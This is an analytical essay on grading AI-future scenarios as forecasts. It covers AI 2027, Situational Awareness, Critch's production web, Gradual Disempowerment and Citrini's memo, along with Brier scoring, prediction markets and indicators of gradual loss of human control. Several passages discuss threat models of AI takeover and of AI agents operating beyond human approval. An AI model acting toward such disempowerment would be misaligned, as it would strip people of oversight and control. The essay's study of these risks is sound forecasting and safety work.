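AI's part in AI research could still turn a short lag into a decisive one. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the level is uncertain, but the rating method alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise. By Amdahl's law, automating 26% of the work makes research about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), which is too little to pull away from rivals with similar tools.

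The same formula gives a tenfold speed-up at 90%. If a leader reaches that point four months before a rival, it does 40 months' worth of research at the old pace before the rival gets there, yet Epoch's measure of the lag might not change, because the gap is still four months. The lead changes since 2024 come from years in which people did most of the research, so they are good evidence that Hanson was right about those years but weak evidence about the years that he and Yudkowsky were mainly arguing over.

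## Why these futures are seldom scored or treated as forecasts

1a3orn reread 700 pages to find a small sample of clear predictions in the 2008 debate. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and within about a year its authors and several outsiders had graded it against events. This contrast might suggest that people check the stories that have a decisive moment and not the others.

The table tests this on nine works, two of which need an introduction. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027, then an intelligence explosion, and in the 2030s a superintelligence that would give its owners a decisive advantage. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post, Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out", as he put it when *AI 2027* came out,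 so the post stops before anything decisive happens.

| Work | Decisive moment? | Dates | Odds or disclaimer | Grading against events | Forecasting questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Yes | Month by month | The authors' "best guess", with odds in separate forecasts | By the authors and several outsiders | A series on Metaculus |
| *Situational Awareness* | Yes | Year by year | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | By several outsiders | General ones about AGI |
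| *What 2026 Looks Like* | No | Year by year | What Kokotajlo expected | Informally, by Alexander | None known |
| *The Age of Em* | No | Within about a century | Under one in a thousand for the exact scenario | None known | None known |
| Drexler's 2019 report | No | None | A model and advice, without odds | By Drexler, in 2023 | None known |
| Critch's production web | No | "Someday" | At least 10% this century for a wider class of such endings | None known | None known |
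| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No | None | An argument, with measures to watch | None known | None known |
| *AI Pathways* | No | Milestones to 2035 | Plausible if certain conditions hold | Mostly too early | On Metaculus |
| Citrini's memo | No | Month by month to June 2028 | A scenario, not a prediction | Mostly too early | Bettors could trade on it |

Whether a work gives dates explains the table better than whether it has a decisive moment. Five of the works give dates. People have graded three of those, and most of what the other two describe is still in the future. Of the four undated works, only Drexler's has been reviewed against later events, and he wrote that review himself. Caplan rated Hanson's book against economic theory, since there were no ems to compare it with. Nine hand-picked works can't prove much, and dates and decisive moments tend to go together, because an author who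 plans a decisive moment has to decide when it happens.

*What 2026 Looks Like* is the most useful exception, since it has dates but no decisive moment. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right, but listed some misses. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. Alexander was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, so he was a friendly judge, but anyone can check the misses he listed.

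### What the graders found

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their own assessment in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario. Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and they judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

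The grade for one of the predictions depended heavily on the grader. The scenario had AI agents scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 72%. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted a best actual score of 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1, which is about a fifth of the predicted progress. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), credited the same model with 80%, or about three-fifths of the predicted progress. It also counted an 82% by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September as only a month late. Companies often publish one score for a model in normal use and a higher one with extra computing power, which may explain the difference.

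The result also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first and got 58–66%. A plain average of all fifteen is 75%, and the median is 84%.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead revised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%, depending on the method. Kokotajlo uses about 75%. The change doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had been among the slowest.

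The scenario has done better on how fast AI improves than on who controls it, and the percentage leaves out its most important miss on the question of one power or many. The scenario gives its leading company a lead of three to nine months. AI Futures Project estimates the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, and a reader replied that it no longer makes sense to call any company the leader, because each is ahead in a different area. The three authors also say that the Chinese government has probably not merged its country's AI projects, as it does in the story.

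*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project by someone who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, gives a similar picture. It splits the scenario into 53 predictions. In April 2026 it classed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Its author thinks the dangers are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. That argument rests largely on one case, Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's Agent-2 was due to do so.

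*Situational Awareness* has also had several graders. For *How did Leopold do* (2026), Jamie Harris had Claude compare the essay's claims with evidence up to March 2026, and had Gemini criticise the result. The clearest miss was on revenue, which Aschenbrenner expected to reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The highest figure Claude found was $60 billion. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was not so bad.

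Another reader built a scorecard for the essay and kept it up to date. At the essay's second anniversary, the scorecard listed three claims as on track (ability, the growth of effective computing power, and investment), one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The claim that open-source AI would fade and leave America with a lasting advantage was graded wrong because open models trailed by only three to six months. Some readers found this harsh because the best models are still proprietary. The scorecard's author had said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models would reverse the grade.

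The intelligence explosion and the decisive advantage were the two claims that were too early to grade. It is also too early to grade the committee vote in AI 2027, which the scenario places in October 2027. So far, graders have scored the events leading up to a decisive moment but not the moment itself. Works without a decisive moment could also describe earlier events for graders to score, but most don't.

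### Waiting for the technology

One explanation is that most of these claims depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Hanson's claims about wages and cities assume cheap brain emulations, and there is nothing to measure without them. Most of AI 2027 also depends on technology that didn't exist when it was written, but graders could start early because its story begins in mid-2025, with clumsy AI assistants that order burritos, and works towards superintelligence from there. Hanson's scenario begins after the change is over, so it has no early stages to grade.

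Conditions can also keep a forecast from ever being wrong. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explained that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival won't count against them if governments slow development. The update presents this as more informative than guessing how much governments will interfere. That is reasonable, but the assumption makes the forecasts somewhat more like Hanson's.

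### A settled world can have a date

Hanson describes how em society works once it has settled down, so his account has no events to check. That doesn't fully explain why nobody scores it, because a description without events can still be scored if it has a date. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a survey of what life would be like in that year. Hanson reports, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, that a 2002 assessment found it 80% correct on computers and communications and 50% correct on other technology.

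The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, also makes predictions without a storyline. Each prediction can be checked within about a year and includes a named event, a threshold or a deadline, and the next edition grades it. Of ten predictions from 2025, the report counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. It warns that it grades its own predictions and that readers should be suspicious of the partial hits.

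Numbers also help a grader find out which part of an argument failed. Around 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI might transform the economy by estimating how much computing power such AI would need. In a retrospective that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Alexander found that her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. But she had expected better algorithms to add 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a roughly fourfold gain, and 200% to a gain of more than 200-fold. Nobody can check the production web this way, because Critch gives no rate at which firms drop their human trading partners.

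### Scenario or prediction

Authors often say that they aren't predicting. Citrini says so in the memo's preface, and Drexler thinks odds are useful to people watching events rather than to people trying to shape them. The disclaimer can be honest. If an author gives a story a 3% chance of coming true, the author wasn't wrong if it doesn't happen.

A work labeled a scenario can still be checked against events. The AI 2027 team checks its scenario by asking how fast events are moving along the path it describes. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so the story started out as something like a forecast. The team could then adjust its estimates when events moved more slowly. Citrini could check its memo the same way. The memo gives figures for unemployment and the S&P 500 in June 2028, and a reader could track both without treating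 the whole memo as a prediction.

Scoring a scenario by its pace can mislead, because a pace of 75% suggests that the world is following the scenario's path, only more slowly. The percentage could stay high for years even if the world is on a different path, where companies stay level with one another and no committee ever gets to make the decisive choice.

### Changes that nobody can see happen

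Unlike a committee vote, the loss of human control in the production web and in *Gradual Disempowerment* has no specific date, so a grader would have no event to record. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made the same point about alignment, saying that people can measure test scores and revenue but can't grade the claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

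The best explanation is that these futures consist almost entirely of claims about gradual social change, which are hard to score. This would still be true if the writers tried harder. Even a team that likes numbers has trouble with such claims. The biggest error in the August update concerned how prominent AI is in the public mind. The survey the team had chosen as its measure showed no increase, but the team thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year before and wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure. The team may be right, but a forecaster who dismisses a bad result for this reason can't then count a good one from the same survey.

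Test scores are also weak evidence against the views of people who expect slow change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also predicted higher scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. It added that the link isn't logically necessary, since someone can expect scores to rise sharply and still think they tell us little about when AI will match people.

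Slow losses do leave traces before the end, however, such as the unsupervised spending that Kulveit and colleagues want to track. They chose, understandably, not to predict how much of this spending there would be in 2030.

### Who gains from being checked

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson blames incentives, writing that people who try to foresee the future seldom get much money or standing for it. He had been part of Xanadu, a project to build linked documents, whose members in the 1980s and early 1990s foresaw much of the World Wide Web.

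Kokotajlo did get credit for his forecasts. His 2021 post became the most popular on his blog, and its record gave readers a reason to take AI 2027 seriously. According to the AI Futures Project, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. But he had made predictions that could be checked within a year or two, and a writer on ems may wait a century for the same credit. Popularity doesn't depend on being right, since Citrini's memo reached an enormous audience long before anyone could check it.

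Grading used to be tedious, unpaid work, but this explains less now that AI can do some of it. Harris relied on Claude for the analysis, and AI agents collect evidence for the Hamburg tracker every week, with a person approving each change of status. The AI graders' work still needs checking. For example, one of Harris's readers thought Anthropic's revenue was only about $20 billion, a third of the highest figure in the evaluation.

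### Why a chain of events convinces people

Readers may also be bad at telling which of these works is likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known example, Linda is a philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

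Experts make the mistake too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although its question covered only some of the ways relations could be suspended. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

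A scenario gives a reason for each step. A reader who gives each of ten steps an 80% chance may think the whole story is about 80% likely, when its chance is only about 11%. For the whole story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

Bostrom named a related problem "good-story bias" in a 2002 paper on human extinction. People judge what is plausible partly from films and novels, which favour entertaining futures. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and nobody to replace it. Such a film would be dull, so people rarely encounter the idea and may underestimate its likelihood.

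Works without a climax don't always escape both errors. Hanson's book partly escapes the first, because many of its claims don't depend on one another. Citrini's memo doesn't, because it describes a chain of events that runs from better software tools to layoffs, weaker spending, failed loans and endangered mortgages. If each of those five steps had an 80% chance given the last, the chance of all five would be 33%, though the smooth telling makes the story seem more likely than that.

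Critch could argue in his defence that several routes lead to the same ending, but his three stories aren't independent because they share the assumption about competition. Three independent routes with an 11% chance each would give about a 30% chance of at least one happening. But if the shared assumption has a 20% chance of being true, the combined chance of all the stories that rely on it can't exceed 20%.

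Good-story bias probably works against the production web, which has no villain and no final battle. That is a reason to give it more credit than it gets at first sight, within limits. A future without heroes also sounds sober, and readers tired of stories about killer robots may believe it for that reason alone.

### How researchers rated the stories

The attention a scenario received is a poor guide to how likely people in the field thought it was. In August 2020 three researchers sent a survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several explanations. One was a single hostile AI that quickly takes over the world, as in Bostrom's book. Two came from Christiano's post, the drift towards easily measured goals and the sudden failure of many influence-seeking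 systems. The others were a war that AI made worse, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. According to the survey, the scenario of a single hostile AI had received far more scrutiny than the rest, and 69% of respondents said they now thought that scenario less likely than when they entered the field.

The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed strongly. At least one person gave each scenario 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They answered more than two years before ChatGPT, and the question left out futures that go well, so the results are best read as a record of opinion in 2020.

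"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Some respondents described the futures they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. The category combines many possibilities, so possibly none of them was more likely than Bostrom's scenario. But in 2020 the published stories, with or without a decisive moment, covered only part of what these researchers were worried about.

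## How to turn such a scenario into questions that can be scored

Readers can supply the dates and figures that the production web and *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out. They have to break each story into claims about cause and effect, find a number that should change if the claim is true, and write a rule for judging on a fixed date whether it changed. Forecasters call a question resolvable if it has a date, a source and a rule that together settle the answer without dispute.

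### Writing the question

Citrini's memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, contains a chain of such claims: software becomes easy to copy, so software companies lay off staff, so households spend less, so other companies lay off staff too. Each causal step could fail even if the ones before it hold.

The next step is to find a quantity on which the story and a rival view disagree. The number of job openings is a good choice, because it collapses in autumn 2026 in Citrini's memo, while Flight's rebuttal for Citadel Securities rests on new demand for workers. Whether AI coding tools improve would not separate the two views, because Flight also expects them to improve.

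In Citrini's invented headline for October 2026, US job openings are below 5.5 million, down 15% in a year, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening. A real report could match one of these figures and miss the others, so the question should use only one. "October" could mean either the month of publication or the month measured. The figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes in October normally describe August, and the figures for October come out in December. The bureau also revises its numbers. A workable version would be "Will the first figure for US job openings that the bureau publishes in October 2026 be below 5.5 million?"

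Vague verbs need numbers as well. In the memo, the S&P 500 "flirted with 8000" by October. Before seeing the index, someone has to decide whether 7,800 counts.

Many claims about these futures concern a quantity that drifts, not a single event. Forecasters can then give a distribution, often by estimating the chance that the quantity will pass each of several thresholds. ClearMarket's *US unemployment above 5% before 2027* (2026) describes an example from early June on the prediction market Kalshi. Traders gave a 27% chance that unemployment would pass 5% before 2027, a 10% chance that it would pass 6%, and almost no chance that it would pass 7%. These figures imply a 73% chance of a peak of 5% or less, a 17% chance of a peak between 5% and 6%, and nearly all of the remaining 10% between 6% and 7%.

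If the scenario is conditional, the question should be too. To test the memo's link between jobs and house prices, forecasters could suppose that weekly claims for unemployment benefit pass 487,000 in 2027, as they do in the memo, and estimate the chance that San Francisco house prices fall by 10% over the next year. Then they would estimate the same chance supposing that claims stay below that level. If Citrini is right, the first probability should be much higher. Only the estimate whose condition comes true gets a score. A gap between the two estimates would not prove that layoffs cause falling prices, since an oil shock could cause both.

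### Scoring the answers

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The forecasts and outcomes below are invented.

| Question | Believer's forecast | Sceptic's forecast | Outcome | Believer's score | Sceptic's score |
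|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings below 5.5 million | 70% | 10% | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Weekly benefit claims above 487,000 | 60% | 5% | No | 0.36 | 0.0025 |
| Data-centre spending above $150 billion a quarter | 95% | 90% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.284 | 0.0075 |

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 30% (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09), but 0.25 if they say 10% to look like a confident sceptic.

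A ladder is scored the same way, by averaging the thresholds' Brier scores. Kalshi's ladder would score about 0.03 if unemployment peaked at 4.6% before 2027, and about 0.18 if it peaked at 5.5%.

The last question in the table shows why the choice of questions matters more than their number. Both forecasters expected the spending, so seeing it happen would reveal little about who is right. A scenario can get many predictions like this right without gaining much support over its rivals. Suppose ten independent claims each have a 90% chance of coming true if the memo is right and an 85% chance if it is wrong. If all ten come true, the evidence favours the memo by a factor of only about 1.8 (0.9/0.85 to the tenth power). A single claim with a 60% chance if the memo is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong would, if it came true, favour the memo by a factor of 12.

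### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute study that tried to measure which questions are worth asking. Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000. Each then named events, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions.

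Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen. From this the researchers calculated each question's "value of information", which depends on both the size of the change and the chance of it. In a simplified example, a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Event A has a 20% chance and would raise the estimate to 13%, while its absence would lower it to 3%, so the average change is 3.2 percentage points. Event B would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 1% chance, and its absence would barely lower the estimate, so the average change is 0.9 points. A is therefore the better question, even though B would change the estimate more if it happened.

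McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions, which came from interviews, with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. The gap was similar for later dates, but with so few forecasters it could have been chance.

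The second most informative question was about what the researchers called administrative disempowerment, which is close to the subject of these futures. It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any one of the following:

- freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of national output for over a year
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
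- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year

It reached 3.55% of the highest possible value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question and 0.23% for a platform question about brain emulation, the technology Hanson writes about. Even the top question, on whether AI causes large numbers of deaths and the response fails, reached only 6.34%.

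The study is small, and the comparison is a little unfair because users of those platforms don't choose questions as warning signs of extinction. The forecasters also made difficult estimates very quickly, and nobody knows whether they would change their minds as they predicted. The researchers want to check this when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. For futures without a decisive moment, the method would also need a different final question, since people can lose their influence without dying out. "Could voters in most democracies still reverse a major economic policy in 2050?" would fit better, although a panel of judges would need to decide the answer.

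### Two series on Metaculus

When Foresight Institute launched *AI Pathways* in 2025, it worked with the forecasting website Metaculus to publish questions on milestones from its tool AI and d/acc scenarios. It also offered a $5,000 prize for the eight people who wrote the best comments on them. The prize rewarded good explanations rather than accurate forecasts. The scenarios run to 2035, so an accuracy prize would have had to wait for years.

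Metaculus also had a series on *AI 2027*, and its menu listed both in November 2025. The two scenarios need different kinds of question. A question writer can take an event and a month straight from *AI 2027*, such as the Chinese theft of an American model in February 2027. The tool AI scenario requires developers to keep holding back from very general and independent systems, which doesn't happen in any particular month, so the writer has to choose a date and find a way to measure whether they are still holding back.

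If the theft hasn't happened by March 2027, the story may just be running late, whereas a failed condition may close the pathway that depends on it. Forecasts on the conditions could also give readers a rough idea of how likely each future is, which Petrini and Erkers left out.

By June 2026 Metaculus had dropped both series from its menu and added a "Labor Hub". Dropping a series from the menu doesn't close its questions, but fewer people probably update their forecasts, and a forecast that nobody updates soon loses its value.

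### Grading the Citrini memo

The memo has more dates and figures than anything else written about a future without a decisive moment. The table lists its main measurable claims.

| Claim in the memo | Due | Would optimists expect it too? | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres | Throughout | Yes | On track |
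| S&P 500 near 8,000 and Nasdaq above 30,000 | October 2026 | Yes | A hit would favour neither side |
| Growth in new contracts at ServiceNow slows from 23% to 14%, and it cuts 15% of its staff | October 2026 | No | Due with its third-quarter results |
| Job openings below 5.5 million | October 2026 | No | Openings were strong in April |
| Real wages fall for most of the year | End of 2026 | No | Open |
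| Ten-year government bond yield falls from 4.3% to 3.2% | About February 2027 | No | In June, investors were thinking about higher interest rates |
| Two quarters of falling output | Mid-2027 | No | Open |
| Weekly benefit claims reach 487,000 | Third quarter of 2027 | No | Open |
| Unemployment at 10.2% | June 2028 | No | Open |

The spending claim is the only one that can be graded with any confidence. The four largest spenders plan to spend about $181 billion a quarter in 2026, though not all of that is for data centres. Citrini deserves little credit for getting this right, since nearly everyone expected heavy spending, and none for the jump in coding tools in late 2025, which happened before the memo came out. Nobody can check the story of the manager who won a 30% discount, because he is anonymous.

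The two sides make different predictions about jobs, and the evidence by June leaned against the memo. Citrini doesn't give an unemployment rate for October 2026, but its figures of 5.5 million openings and 1.7 unemployed people per opening imply about 9.4 million unemployed, or 5.5% of a labour force of roughly 170 million. Kalshi traders gave a 27% chance that the rate would pass 5% by the end of the year and a 10% chance that it would pass 6%, so their chance for 5.5% was somewhere in between, even with the later deadline.

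Citrini's memo could still get many parts right and be wrong as a whole. Software companies might shrink, shopping assistants might avoid card fees and openings for office workers might collapse, while the displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay. Most of the predictions in the table would then be correct, but there would be no crisis. *AI 2027* has had the same problem, since many of its predictions have been correct but no company is far in the lead. It helps to score the links between predictions with conditional questions, and to ask a separate question about the scenario as a whole.

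### The bet on the memo

A separate question on the whole memo already exists. Kalshi opened a market on the "Citrini scenario" on 25 February 2026. A "yes" contract pays $1 if at least three of five conditions appear in official releases before July 2028. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* sets out the rules:

- unemployment above 10%
- the S&P 500 more than 30% below its level when the market opened
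- Zillow's house price index down more than 10% in a year in New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Houston or Phoenix
- labour's share of gross domestic income below 50% in any quarter
- consumer prices lower than a year earlier in any month

The memo's own ending would probably win the bet. Unemployment of 10.2% counts, though only because the figure comes out on the last day allowed, and so does the 11% fall in San Francisco house prices. The S&P 500, at roughly 4,960, is 38% below its peak of about 8,000 but only 28% below its level of about 6,900 when the market opened, so it misses the threshold. The bet would then depend on the labour share or on falling prices. Employees' pay was already only 51–52% of gross domestic income in 2024, so the labour share would probably fall below 50% with so many people out of work. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 60% share, which would leave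 a much wider gap, but they use a broader measure of labour income.

The conditions also don't mention AI. The financial crisis of 2008–09 would have satisfied three of them, since shares fell by more than half, house prices in several of the listed cities fell by more than 10% in a year, and consumer prices in mid-2009 were lower than a year before. Unemployment peaked at 10.0%, just short of the threshold. So an ordinary financial crisis could produce a "yes", and the price is at best an upper limit on the chance that Citrini's story comes true.

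Kalshi reported in March that the price had risen from about 10 cents to over 30, and that people had traded more than $14 million. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), a page updated on 14 June, lists the last trade at 29 cents. That seems high, because no other American downturn since 1945 appears to qualify, and one such crisis in about 80 years gives a chance of roughly 3% for a period of this length. Traders might think AI has made a crisis ten times as likely, but they gave almost no chance to unemployment above 7% by the end of 2026. If they are right about that, most of the damage would have to happen in the following 18 months.

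Thin trading may explain more. Someone who was sure the memo was wrong could buy a "no" contract for about 70 cents and collect $1 in July 2028, a gain of about 43% in two years. Enough buyers would push the price of "yes" down. But Octagon AI lists only $876 of trading in the previous day and about $192,000 of positions still open, out of almost $26 million traded in total. The price in June therefore reflected the opinions of few people.

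### Indicators for the production web

Question writers have to derive dates and quantities from the steps of Critch's production web story. The thresholds below are judgement calls for 2032.

| Indicator | Latest published value | Would count for the story | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms in which software can approve contracts above $1 million without a person | No count; firms using AI agents are a poor substitute | Over half, and more in the most competitive industries | Under a tenth, or no link with competition |
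| Trade between firms in which no person approves either side of the deal | None | Over a quarter of the total | Under 5% |
| Household spending as a share of US output | About 70% | Under 60% while output grows quickly | Still between 65% and 72% |
| Listed companies whose auditors refuse to approve the accounts because they can't trace automated transactions | None | Over 5% | Close to zero |
| Firms that pass a yearly drill in which the owners stop automated operations for a day and withdraw a fixed sum | None | The share falls, fastest where competition is fiercest | Nearly all pass, even in the most competitive industries |
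| Managers who would bring back human approval if their rivals did | None | A majority of those who dropped it | Few |

Most of the middle column is empty, so a forecaster starting now would first have to persuade a statistics office or a research institute to collect the data. Substitute measures can easily mislead, as the first row shows. Octagon AI repeats a figure that 67% of Fortune 500 companies were running AI agents in the spring of 2026, most often in customer service. That figure measures how many firms use agents, but Critch's story is about firms whose agents nobody checks. A company can use thousands of agents and still have a person sign every large contract.

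High values in the first two rows would also fit a good future. In Drexler's economy of services, much trade might need no approval while owners were content and could stop it whenever they liked. The drill in the fifth row is the best test of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano over whether well-behaved AI managers would keep handing over money when their owners asked. Companies would least like to fill in that row, but a regulator could require the drill, as bank regulators require stress tests.

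A boom in data centres lowers the third row's household share of output for a few years, even if everything in them eventually serves people. A forecaster should therefore average the share over perhaps five years and treat a low value on its own as weak evidence.

Critch's "Someday" also gives question writers no starting date, but they can count from an event instead. For example, they could ask whether unapproved trade will pass 10% within three years of the date when a quarter of large firms let software approve large contracts. If firms never reach a quarter, the question lapses and no forecast is scored. If they do, forecasters find out within three years whether the second step follows from the first. The first step would need its own question with a fixed date, because otherwise the story could not be marked wrong if that step never happened.

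### Slow answers and disputed causes

Even good questions can take too long to resolve. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed forecasts of AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The rules in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) included questions that would resolve only after the organisers had judged the tournament and paid the prizes, usually more than two years ahead. Forecasters have little reason to work hard on such questions. Asking for yearly values of a slow-moving quantity gives earlier feedback. For example, someone who expects the household share of output to reach 60% in 2032 should be willing to forecast its value in 2028.

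Disputes about the cause are harder to avoid, and a question about whether "AI caused" something will often lead to one. A company that cuts staff because its sales are poor may say that AI replaced the workers, since that sounds better to investors, and another may blame the economy for cuts that AI made possible. The question on administrative disempowerment has a similar problem, because if officials write a rule and a program freezes accounts under it, people will argue over whether the AI did it.

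It is better to look for a pattern that AI would produce and other causes usually don't. In Citrini's memo, openings for office workers collapse while openings in construction, health care and the trades hold fairly steady. In an ordinary recession, construction is among the first industries to suffer. So a question writer could ask, without mentioning AI in the rule, whether openings in software, finance and consulting fall at least 20 percentage points further over a year than openings in construction. Higher interest rates would tend to push that gap the other way. A slump confined to technology and finance, like the one after the dot-com crash of 2000, could still produce the gap without AI, so the writer would want a second pattern, such as rising output per worker in the industries that are cutting jobs.
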